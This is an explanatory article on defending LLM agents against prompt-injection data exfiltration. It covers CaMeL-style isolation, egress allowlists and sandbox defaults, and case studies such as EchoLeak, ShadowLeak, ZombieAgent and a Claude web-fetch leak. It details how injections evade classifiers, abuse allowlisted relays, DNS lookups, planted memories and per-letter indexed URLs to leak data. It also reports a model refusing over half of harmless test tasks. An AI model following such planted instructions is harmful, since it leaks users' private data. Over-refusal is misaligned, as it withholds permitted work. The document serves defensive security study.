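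Labeling the whole run is crude because everything the agent does after reading one untrusted item counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that item. A more dangerous weakness is that the framework defaults to treating a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. Microsoft lists both problems among the current limitations of the feature, which it released as experimental in May 2026 along with a similar option in GitHub's command-line coding agent. McKerchar had found no mainstream agent software that used CaMeL or the dual-model pattern.

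The tracking can also miss leaks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found such a case in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program starts with a public flag set to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program never changes the flag, so CaMeL leaves it marked public, although anyone who sees the flag can now work out that the balance is high. Each run leaks only one such fact, but CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking does not cover, and repeated runs could reveal a whole secret bit by bit. The attacker can't write the program directly, so such a leak would normally require the planner to write vulnerable code by chance.

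Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to prevent such errors and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels follow the data. They then used the language to build an agent called Randori.

### How much work still gets done

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, plus planted instructions that try to divert the agent. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original evaluation. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL team recorded two successful attacks. In one, the agent paid a bill as a document instructed, a type of attack the team had excluded from the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews, but the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack.

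CaMeL has completed far fewer tasks in later tests by other researchers. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defense, reports a rerun in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The rerun used the released code with an adapter, which may explain part of the drop. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that delegate work to other agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL was not quite enough, because one agent could paste untrusted text into its instructions to another, whose planner then treated it as a request from its user. The paper's successor to CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, passes such text in a separate variable that the second planner can't read. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with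 CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

| System and model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 0% | 30% | *SecureClaw* |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo banking | 0.4% | 67% | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo banking | 0% | 38% | Garby and colleagues |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo banking | 0.5% | 75% | Garby and colleagues |
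| No isolation, GPT-4.1 | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 36.1% | 78% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Multi-CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 0% | 25% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| No isolation, GPT-5.5 | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 0% | 87% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 0% | 66% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

Multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completed work by about 20 percentage points and brought no security gain that this test could measure, because no attack had succeeded against the model without it. Isolation may still help strong models, since AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as general robustness. But a developer who uses a current model accepts a definite loss of completed work in exchange for protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

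Isolation seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like security tests. It completed 91% of the tasks it attempted without isolation and 84% with multi-CaMeL.

Much of CaMeL's protection comes from planning before it reads untrusted text. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the banking test's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. Across two models, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded against CaMeL without policies. Turning the policies on stopped all the attacks but cut the number of completed tasks roughly in half. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies, so their figures show the drawbacks of isolated planning alone, but not whether an attacker could have changed the address in an otherwise correct plan.

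### A mail assistant

A mail assistant is much harder to isolate than one that summarizes web pages. Dana's inbox contains her private data, and any stranger can put text into it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, examine an assistant of this kind. One of their sample requests is to reply to an email with the information its sender wants, using the user's other recent emails. Suppose a supplier has written to Dana about the school project, and she asks for such a reply. The planner can write the whole plan without reading the email:

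1. Open the supplier's email.
2. Have the reader work out what the supplier wants to know.
3. Search Dana's mail for the answer.
4. Have the reader draft a reply from the email and the search results.
5. Send the draft to the supplier.

The supplier can't add a step that forwards the mailbox to someone else, but a planted instruction can make the reader search for the bid in the second and third steps. In the fourth, the reader has both the hostile email and the bid in its context window. The fifth step then sends the reader's output to the supplier, as Dana requested. A rule about permitted recipients would not stop this, because the supplier is the intended recipient. Dana could check the draft first, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the reader could hide the data in invisible characters.

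Labels do catch this leak. In a similar example from Microsoft, Alex's agent has read a sales preview from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Alex and Priya may read the preview, and Alex and Marco may read the question. Only Alex may read both, so the agent can't send Marco a reply based on both messages without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on the preview, the agent could have sent the reply automatically.

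The same rule would stop the bid from reaching the supplier, however well the reader had hidden it. It would also stop many harmless replies. For example, it would block a reply telling the supplier a delivery date that the site manager had emailed to Dana, because the date came from a message the supplier was not allowed to read. Dana would therefore have to approve a large share of the assistant's useful replies, and Willison expects users who face constant approval requests to grant them without looking.

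A developer can reduce the number of approvals by limiting what passes between readers. One reader could see only the supplier's email and choose from a short list of topics, such as "delivery date" or "invoice status". Another could then look up that topic in Dana's mail without seeing the supplier's text. The supplier could at most make the first reader choose the wrong topic. Other messages in the mailbox may be hostile too, so the developer would need a separate reader to examine each one, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for searching a set of files. This design works well for routine questions but fails on any question the developer did not put on the list.

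The planner also has to commit to its steps before it knows what the email says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this will rarely matter for mail, because an assistant should not take new instructions from untrusted messages anyway. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, however, most failures occurred because the agent discovered that it needed another step only after reading something, when it could no longer change the plan.

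One way around this is to plan for several possibilities in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did so in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost every step depends on what appears. Their planner wrote programs with about 40 branches on average, and the isolated agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. In Dana's case, a hostile email could steer the assistant into a branch that sends a price list, so the developer would have to make every branch safe for every sender.

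Some requests tell the agent to follow instructions in a message, such as "pay this bill as it instructs". For these, Randori lets the planner *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, that is, explicitly mark it as trusted for that purpose. In 1,296 attacked runs across three models, Randori failed twice, both times on a task of this kind in which the attacker had replaced the payment instructions. Without endorsement, Randori blocks that attack but completes fewer tasks (30 of 48 instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus).

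## Blocking outbound requests by destination

Isolating the model means rebuilding the agent, which often then completes fewer tasks. Egress filtering restricts the agent's connections without changing the agent. Under *default-deny egress*, software outside the model refuses every outbound connection unless the destination is on an allowlist. A denylist instead permits every destination except known bad ones. It is weak against exfiltration because an attacker can spend a few dollars to register a new domain that no list contains yet.

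An allowlist can keep Dana's assistant from contacting the attacker's server without recognizing 412000 as a price, but its protection depends on how the software matches hostnames. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the rules for Codex, the company's coding agent. The entry `example.com` permits only that host. The entry `*.example.com` permits every subdomain, such as `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` itself. If one rule permits a host and another denies it, the host is blocked. Wildcards are risky because many hosting services give each customer a subdomain, so a wildcard for the service also permits any site the attacker sets up there.

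### Where to enforce the rule

The simplest place to block requests is the *tool wrapper*, the code that carries out the model's tool calls. Before fetching a page, it compares the address with the list. This can be enough for an agent like Dana's, which reaches the web only through one page-fetching tool. Coding agents are harder to control because they write and run programs. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, points out that once the wrapper has started another program, it can't monitor or control what that program does. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to call a restricted one.

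A *proxy* makes connections on the agent's behalf and can apply one list of destinations to every program that uses it. But a program can bypass the proxy and connect directly unless it is prevented from doing so, for example by a *sandbox*, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program and everything it starts. According to Anthropic, programs in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. This proxy checks each domain and asks the user about new ones.

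A *firewall* filters the traffic of a whole machine or network. Many firewalls filter by numeric address, but an allowlist usually contains domain names, and the address behind a name can change. OpenAI supplies a sample firewall for Codex but tells developers who rely on it to add their own protection against such changes.

The *name resolver*, which looks up the numeric address for each server name, can be set to look up only names on the list. This doesn't stop a program that already has the numeric address. An attacker who controls a domain can also reach machines inside the victim's network by changing the domain's address between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. Codex blocks names that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI says this check only reduces the risk.

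None of these measures affects the images in Dana's chat window, because her own browser requests them. The developer needs to restrict those with a *content security policy*, a web page's rules for where the browser may load images, scripts and other material from. The policy covers only that page, so a mail program or chat app that also displays the assistant's message needs its own rule.

### What coding agents allow by default

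The table compares the defaults of Codex and Claude Code, using OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026 and Anthropic's as of October. The entry for Claude Code's cloud version comes from Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide.

| Agent | What commands can reach by default | How access widens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Nothing | The user approves a command or turns on network access |
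| Codex in the cloud | The network during setup, nothing once the agent starts work | The user turns on internet access for that environment |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Whatever the user can reach, because the sandbox is off | Permission rules and prompts decide which commands run |
| Claude Code with the sandbox turned on | Nothing until someone approves a domain | The user approves each new domain |
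| Claude Code in the cloud | Listed domains | The user selects full access |

Codex in the cloud also deletes secrets after setup, before the agent starts work. Setup may need a password to install private software, for example, but the agent has neither that password nor a connection when it starts reading possibly hostile files.

When a developer turns on network access for Codex on the user's computer, commands have unrestricted access unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy feature, which is off by default. With the proxy on and an empty list of allowed destinations, commands can't reach any external destination.

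Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its domain list does not limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. Locally run connectors to other tools have the user's full access, as do *hooks*, scripts that run automatically at set points. Developers could easily assume that the domain list covers all of these. Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

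Two other defaults weaken the sandbox. If it can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude may retry the command outside it. Depending on the mode, the user or a second model has to approve the retry, but the most permissive mode requires no approval. Developers can turn off both behaviors.

NVIDIA's team considers egress control mandatory for agents that run code. It recommends narrow allowlists, user approval for any other connection, and a company-wide denylist that individual users can't override. According to *Running Codex Safely* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI takes a similar approach in its own use of Codex, allowing expected destinations, requiring approval for unknown ones, and silently refusing those on a blocked list.

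NVIDIA argues that software should never remember an approval, because an attacker could later exploit a permission that the user gave for a good reason. Claude Code, by contrast, let users permanently allow a destination, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation. Users tend to approve constant requests without reading them, so asking every time is practical only if the allowlist already covers nearly everything the agent needs.

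The agent must also not be able to change the list. Coding agents often keep settings in the project folder, where a hijacked agent could edit them. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the sandbox block every write to the agent's configuration files, even if the user would approve it.

### The Silent Egress experiment

In February 2026, Lan and colleagues tested how often a small agent leaks a secret and which defenses prevent the leak. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The system automatically fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the context window, which also held the secret.

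The researchers planted a command in a web page for the agent to send the secret to their server. They varied where the command appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether it was to send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), though some of these requests arrived without the secret. It never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In the 240 runs where the page asked for the secret in one piece, the agent contacted the server 238 times and sent sensitive data in the first request 232 times. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply gave no sign of the leak.

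The 88.1% was measured on a small model with no added protection, in a setup that favored the attacker. The secret was in plain view, and the system prompt only described how to call tools. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the injection rates Anthropic reported in 2026 fell as its models improved.

The researchers then tested defenses on one combination, in which the command was in the body of a page that the agent reached directly. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

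| Defense | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that calls web content data, never commands | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |

The hardened system prompt helped, but the agent still leaked in 20 of 30 runs. With delimiters added, it leaked in 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

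The zero for the allowlist was expected, because the list contained three company hosts and `example.com`, and the attacker's domain was deliberately chosen from outside it. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the software blocked the request each time. This confirms that the check worked, but a real agent may need a much longer list, and the experiment did not measure how often an attacker could get through one.

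The allowlist also left the model under the attacker's control. If the planted command had named a permitted destination that the attacker could read, the secret would probably have leaked in every run.

Lan and colleagues filter suspicious addresses with a denylist, which they call "redirect detection" although the rules they list do not follow redirects. The rules block numeric addresses, certain domain endings, and paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". The paper's sample attack uses one of these words in its path, which may explain the perfect result. An attacker could avoid the path rule by renaming the path.

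### How EchoLeak got past three filters

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what can happen when an attacker studies a real allowlist. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, now part of Cato Networks, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack.

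1. The attacker sends an employee an email with planted instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with confidential data in the image's address.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and the data reaches the attacker.

Microsoft had a defense against each stage of this attack. The first was a classifier meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model. The researchers phrased their email as instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. It had evidently learned to detect text addressed to an assistant, but the model also follows instructions addressed to a person.

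The second defense removed external links from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text that has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognized the usual form but missed another. It also missed the equivalent form for images, so the attack did not need the employee to click anything.

The content security policy was the last defense, and it stopped the browser from loading an image directly from the attacker's server. It allowed images from about 30 names and patterns, nearly all for Microsoft services. The researchers searched these services for one that would forward a request. According to Ravia, an ordinary redirect would not have worked because the browser would not follow it when loading an image.

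They first found a SharePoint feature that fetches material from any address it receives, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The policy's wildcard for all of SharePoint permitted that site's subdomain. They then found a similar service in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the data. The policy governs only the browser, so it did not block the server's request.

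The three filters gave less protection than it might seem, because the researchers could develop a bypass for each one separately. They found a way past the classifier, then the link filter, then the image policy, and finally combined the three bypasses.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives the timeline of the disclosure and repair. Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun partial repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the vulnerability publicly on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, but Copilot remained at least partly exposed for about four months after the report.

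A year later, the image policy failed in the same way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained text that Copilot treated as a request, and the answer again included an image with data in its address. Microsoft's software disabled such images only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser had already requested this one. The request went to Bing, which had been on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives.

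Varonis advises security teams to check their lists for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users. Microsoft has repaired SearchLeak.

### Redirects

Some trusted sites have an *open redirect*, a page that forwards visitors to any address contained in the link. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can use open redirects to get around an allowlist, though they did not test this.

Suppose the allowlist for Dana's assistant includes a travel site with an open redirect. The planted instruction contains an address on that site, with the attacker's address and the bid embedded in it. If the tool wrapper checks only the first address and then follows redirects automatically, the bid reaches the attacker. The wrapper can prevent this by checking each address before following the redirect. A proxy that handles all traffic already checks each address, because each redirect is a new connection.

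Checking each step of a redirect would not have stopped EchoLeak. A filter can block the second request in a redirect because the agent's own computer makes it. In EchoLeak, a Microsoft server made the second request, so it did not pass through any filter on the employee's side.

### The attacker's own account

In 2025, Anthropic gave limited network access to the code that Claude runs for users of its chat product. The default setting, "Package managers only", was named after the services programmers download software from. *Claude Pirate*, published by security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red in October 2025, reported that the first entry on the list of allowed destinations was Anthropic's own API.

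That interface lets customers upload files to their accounts. Rehberger planted instructions in a document that made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and use the attacker's access key to upload it to the attacker's account. One upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, far more than fits in an image URL.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this was a mistake and that such leaks count as vulnerabilities. The route still worked in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in Cowork two days after Anthropic released that product. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a different scenario.

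A domain list can't prevent this leak without also blocking legitimate uploads, because both go to the same host and differ only in the access key. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox allow connections only to the logged-in user's account. A credential proxy could enforce this by replacing any key the agent supplies with the user's own. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic, whereas Claude Code's network filter, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, restricted domains without otherwise inspecting what passed through.

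### Permitted services that accept text

An attacker can leak data through a permitted site that publishes what people send it, even without a special upload feature. Coding agents commonly need GitHub to download software, for example, but anyone can read data posted there in a public comment. Rehberger suspected that other entries on the "Package managers only" list would allow similar leaks. Codex in the cloud has a ready-made list called "Common Dependencies", and PromptArmor says researchers have demonstrated leaks through it that still work.

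A developer can permit a site for reading only. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that the allowlist for Codex in the cloud can restrict request types as well as domains. An agent that can only request pages can't post a comment in the usual way. But a page request can still carry data in its address, and some sites store that data, as Google's did in the Superhuman leak.

The destination may even be the user's own inbox, as in the Copilot Cowork leak. Willison (2026) notes that the leaked data could include download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service. Since these links can work without a login, one short link could give the attacker a whole file.

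### Expired domains and name lookups

Salesforce's Agentforce had two leaks that got past its domain controls in different ways. The first, which researchers called ForcedLeak, came to light in 2025. The security news site BeyondMachines reports that Salesforce's list of trusted domains still included one that had expired, which the researchers registered for $5. They reported the problem on July 28, and Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce on September 8.

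PromptArmor explains that the new control replaces every untrusted address in the agent's output with fixed text. This leaves no image for the browser to load and no link for the user to click. The Hacker News (2025) quotes a description of it as "a crucial defense-in-depth control" for cases where an injection has already succeeded.

SalesBleed, a name-lookup leak that Zenity Labs disclosed in September 2026, got past this control. Poireault reports that the planted instructions could have been written to request any data the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes customer accounts and contacts.

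Name lookups can leak data even when no connection follows. If a program wants to contact `412000.attacker.example`, its computer first queries a resolver for the numeric address. Unless the resolver already has the answer, the query reaches the server responsible for `attacker.example`, which the attacker runs. The attacker can then read the bid, 412000, from the requested name, even if a firewall blocks the connection afterwards.

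Claude Code had a similar weakness in 2025. It ran certain commands without asking the user, including network diagnostic tools such as `ping`. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* showed that these tools could leak the contents of local files through DNS lookups, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2025-55284. The commands presumably seemed harmless because people normally use them to test connections.

NVIDIA recommends restricting DNS lookups to designated, trusted resolvers. This stops a program from querying an attacker's resolver directly. But a trusted resolver that accepts queries for any name will still forward those for the attacker's domain, so it also has to apply the allowlist. Another solution is to give the sandbox no resolver. Programs inside it then pass the server's name to the proxy, which checks the allowlist before looking the name up. The Silent Egress experiment used only web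 requests, so its results don't cover exfiltration through DNS lookups.

### When an allowlist is enough

An allowlist that covers every outbound channel prevents exfiltration if the developer can list in advance every destination the agent legitimately needs, and if no destination on the list relays data to outsiders or lets them read it.

Some agents can meet both conditions. A coding agent that only has to run tests may need no network access after setup installs its software. An assistant that answers questions using a company's internal documents may need to reach only one server, which outsiders can't access. In these cases, a short list is strong protection even if the model follows every planted instruction.

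The second condition is hard to check for a longer list. Microsoft runs both Teams and Bing, yet it missed that each would fetch an attacker's address. A developer who permits another company's service usually knows less about its features and can't control which ones the company adds later. Ownership can also change, so the developer has to keep checking the list after deploying the agent.

Dana's assistant does not meet the first condition. She wants it to compare hotels on sites that neither she nor the developer has heard of, and a list that permits all of those sites would also permit the attacker's site.

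## Allowing only public addresses, or no live requests

OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites for ChatGPT, which browses the whole web. Besides the problem of redirects, a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through the warnings without thinking.

In January 2026 OpenAI explained that ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a *crawler*, a program that discovers web pages much as a search engine does, has already found that exact address on the public web. In February it announced a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, in which ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages.

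### The public-address check

OpenAI's crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, accounts or personal data, records the addresses it finds in an index. Before the agent loads a page or an image, ordinary software looks for the exact address in that index. If the address is there, the software loads it. Otherwise, it either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for the user to open the link. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT also seems to accept any address the user has typed into the chat.

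The check is meant to ensure that the address was not built from the user's data. In Dana's case, the model built the attacker's address by adding 412000 to the end. The crawler has no access to her conversation, so its index would contain that address only if somebody had already published it. The software would therefore stop the request.

Matching the exact address also blocks some leaks that domain lists allow. EchoLeak's image address belonged to a permitted Microsoft service, but the address contained confidential data, so a crawler would not have recorded it. The same applies to a link that contains the bid and goes through an open redirect on a travel site.

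But users often want the agent to compose an address from their data. If Dana asks for hotel prices on particular nights, the booking site may well put the dates and the number of guests into the address of its results page. A crawler is unlikely to have recorded that exact address, and it won't have recorded a private link to a shared document or a page that went online a minute ago. In each case the agent has to find another source or show Dana a warning.

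OpenAI promises only that the check prevents data from leaking unnoticed through the web address itself. A page that passes can still contain false information or planted instructions.

### From the first report to the 2026 rule

In April 2023 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak conversation data through automatically loaded images. OpenAI had no bug bounty program then, and Rehberger recalls little interest in fixing the flaw. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat in May 2023 with a content security policy.

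OpenAI introduced its first countermeasure in December 2023. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how the ChatGPT website began to send each image address to an OpenAI service called `url_safe`, and loaded the image only if the service approved the address. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Rehberger tested 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, which was enough to leak the word "hi" one letter at a time. The website called the service, so OpenAI had to add the check to each app separately, and the iPhone app did not yet have it.

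Rehberger kept finding ways around the check. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* demonstrates a bypass that sent a user's past chats to an outside server. OpenAI strengthened `url_safe` around August 2025.

By then the security company Radware had found a part of ChatGPT where no such check seemed to apply. Deep Research is a mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that starts with an email containing hidden instructions:

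1. The user asks Deep Research for a report on the day's emails.
2. The agent reads the attacker's email and a genuine one with an employee's name and home address.
3. The agent opens a web address that belongs to the attacker and contains those details.

OpenAI's servers made the request in the third step, so neither a company's network filters nor rules in the employee's browser could detect it. Radware observed no restriction on the addresses the agent could open directly.

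At first, the agent would not put readable personal data into an address, even when it agreed to contact the attacker's server. The researchers got past this by having the model encode the data first, supposedly to protect it. The software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. The attack succeeded every time in repeated tests.

Radware reported ShadowLeak on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Radware told The Record that it had not seen attackers use the flaw (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*).

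OpenAI then allowed ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that unmodified addresses can still leak private data. The attacker's email supplied a separate address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening these addresses one after another. To preserve the order of the characters, the researchers prepared a separate set of addresses for each character position.

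They also made the leak permanent. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from opening attacker-supplied addresses stored in its *memory*, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The researchers instead stored an instruction to read a particular email that contained the addresses. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each message, even in new conversations.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT stopped opening links from emails unless they met certain conditions, such as appearing in a well-known public index. Six weeks later, OpenAI published its account of the public-address check and a technical paper.

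### How much a choice of address reveals

The index makes an attack like ZombieAgent harder, because the crawler must already have recorded the attacker's addresses. But the attacker can publish pages and wait for the crawler to find them. Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could extend the encoding to thousands of pages. OpenAI's paper also acknowledges this bypass.

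The model did not compose any of these addresses from private data, but its choice among them can depend on that data and so reveal some of it. Choosing one of *N* addresses conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, where a *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each request can therefore convey up to about 5.2 bits with 36 addresses, or 12 bits with 4,096.

The table shows how many requests an attacker would need with the most efficient code. A six-digit price takes about 20 bits. The access key in the last column is 128 random bits.

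| Indexed addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit price | Requests for an access key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 7 |

An attacker may not need the exact figure. Suppose a competitor of Dana's firm publishes 1,000 pages, one for each 1,000-euro range. From a single request, the competitor would learn that the firm bid between 412,000 and 413,000 euros, which is enough to underbid it.

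These numbers are upper limits. The planted text has to explain the code to the model, and a code with thousands of entries takes a lot of text to explain and gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

Rehberger suggests reducing the flow of data by caching each response for a few minutes, so that a second request for the same page never reaches the attacker's server, or by forbidding the agent to visit the same address twice in one session. Either measure would garble a simple spelling code. If the model spelled out 412000 using ten addresses, one for each digit from 0 to 9, the server would see 4, 1, 2 and a single 0, and the attacker could not tell how many zeros followed the 2.

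A ban on repeat visits also limits the total data an attacker can receive, which would otherwise grow with every request. The first request can go to any of 36 addresses, the second to any of the remaining 35, and so on, so the sequence of requests can encode about 140 bits per session. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which of the 36 pages the agent opened, which is at most 36 bits.

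However, ZombieAgent gets around both measures by using a separate set of addresses for each character position. To leak a six-digit number, the attacker needs 60 indexed addresses, ten for each position. The agent opens six of them, each only once, and the order in which the requests arrive does not matter. A 30-character string of letters and digits requires 1,080 addresses. The ban therefore forces the attacker to get more pages indexed, but a determined attacker could do that. The ban also resets with each session, and a planted memory can continue the leak in the next conversation.

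Capping the number of requests would limit the leak more directly. In 2023 Rehberger proposed that ChatGPT show only one image per answer, or a handful at most. Five requests, each to one of 36 addresses, can carry at most 26 bits. A cap of five would therefore protect most of a 128-bit key, but 26 bits would be enough to reveal Dana's bid. The cap would also hamper an agent that has to read 50 pages for a report.

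Even so, the public-address check is much better than a rule that lets the model write its own addresses. A single address written by the model can carry a whole paragraph of private text, whereas an attacker who relies on indexed pages has to prepare them in advance and extract the data a few bits at a time. Rehberger calls the check "a significant improvement" but does not consider the problem solved.

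### The leak through Claude's web fetch tool

Anthropic's web fetch tool for Claude, released in September 2025, restricts addresses by where in the conversation they came from, not by whether they are public. According to Willison's description at the time, Claude could open addresses that appeared in the user's messages, in earlier search results or fetched pages, or in the results of tools that the developer runs, but not addresses it had composed itself.

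Willison considered the ban on composed addresses the most valuable part, but noticed a weakness in the rest. Many applications paste untrusted text into the user's message, and any address in that text then counts as the user's own.

In July 2026 the security researcher Ayush Paul exploited another permitted source, the links inside pages that Claude had already fetched (Willison, 2026). Paul built a website that posed as a coffee shop with a login procedure for AI assistants. The procedure led Claude through a series of pages, each with a link for every possible next letter. Claude followed the links that spelled out the user's name, employer and home city, which it knew from its memories of past conversations. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked it in a browser would have seen nothing suspicious.

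In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb estimates that the attack could have conveyed about 143 bits in roughly 30 requests. Each page had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each request conveyed up to 4.75 bits. The user had never told Claude which city he came from, but Claude worked it out from the name of a high-school hackathon, so an attacker can also extract facts that the user never stated.

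A ban on repeat visits would not have stopped Paul, because each address was one letter longer than the one before. OpenAI's index would have been a bigger obstacle, because Paul's server could generate pages on demand but a crawler would have to record about 200 trillion of them to cover every ten-character name. An attacker who knew about the index could switch to ZombieAgent's method, which needs only 270 pages for the same names.

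Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links inside the pages it fetches. It paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem. Claude can still open addresses that the user supplies or that its search tool returns. This blocks Paul's attack, but it also prevents Claude from following links from a long manual's table of contents. As a compromise, dyb suggests allowing links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. In principle, an attacker whose pages appear in the search results could still learn something from which result Claude opens, but it would be much harder to get a page for every letter of the alphabet into those results.

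### Lockdown Mode

An attacker learns which page the agent chose because the request reaches the attacker's server. Lockdown Mode prevents this for web browsing by having ChatGPT read cached copies. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) states that no live request leaves the company's own network. The model's choice of page therefore sends the attacker no information, however many pages are cached.

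OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on February 13, 2026, for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. It began offering the mode to personal accounts and small businesses on June 4. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the restrictions as of December.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be out of date or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web |
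| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor | No network access, even if the user would approve it |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis |

Users can still upload files and generate images. The mode does not change ChatGPT's memory or the user's ability to share a conversation.

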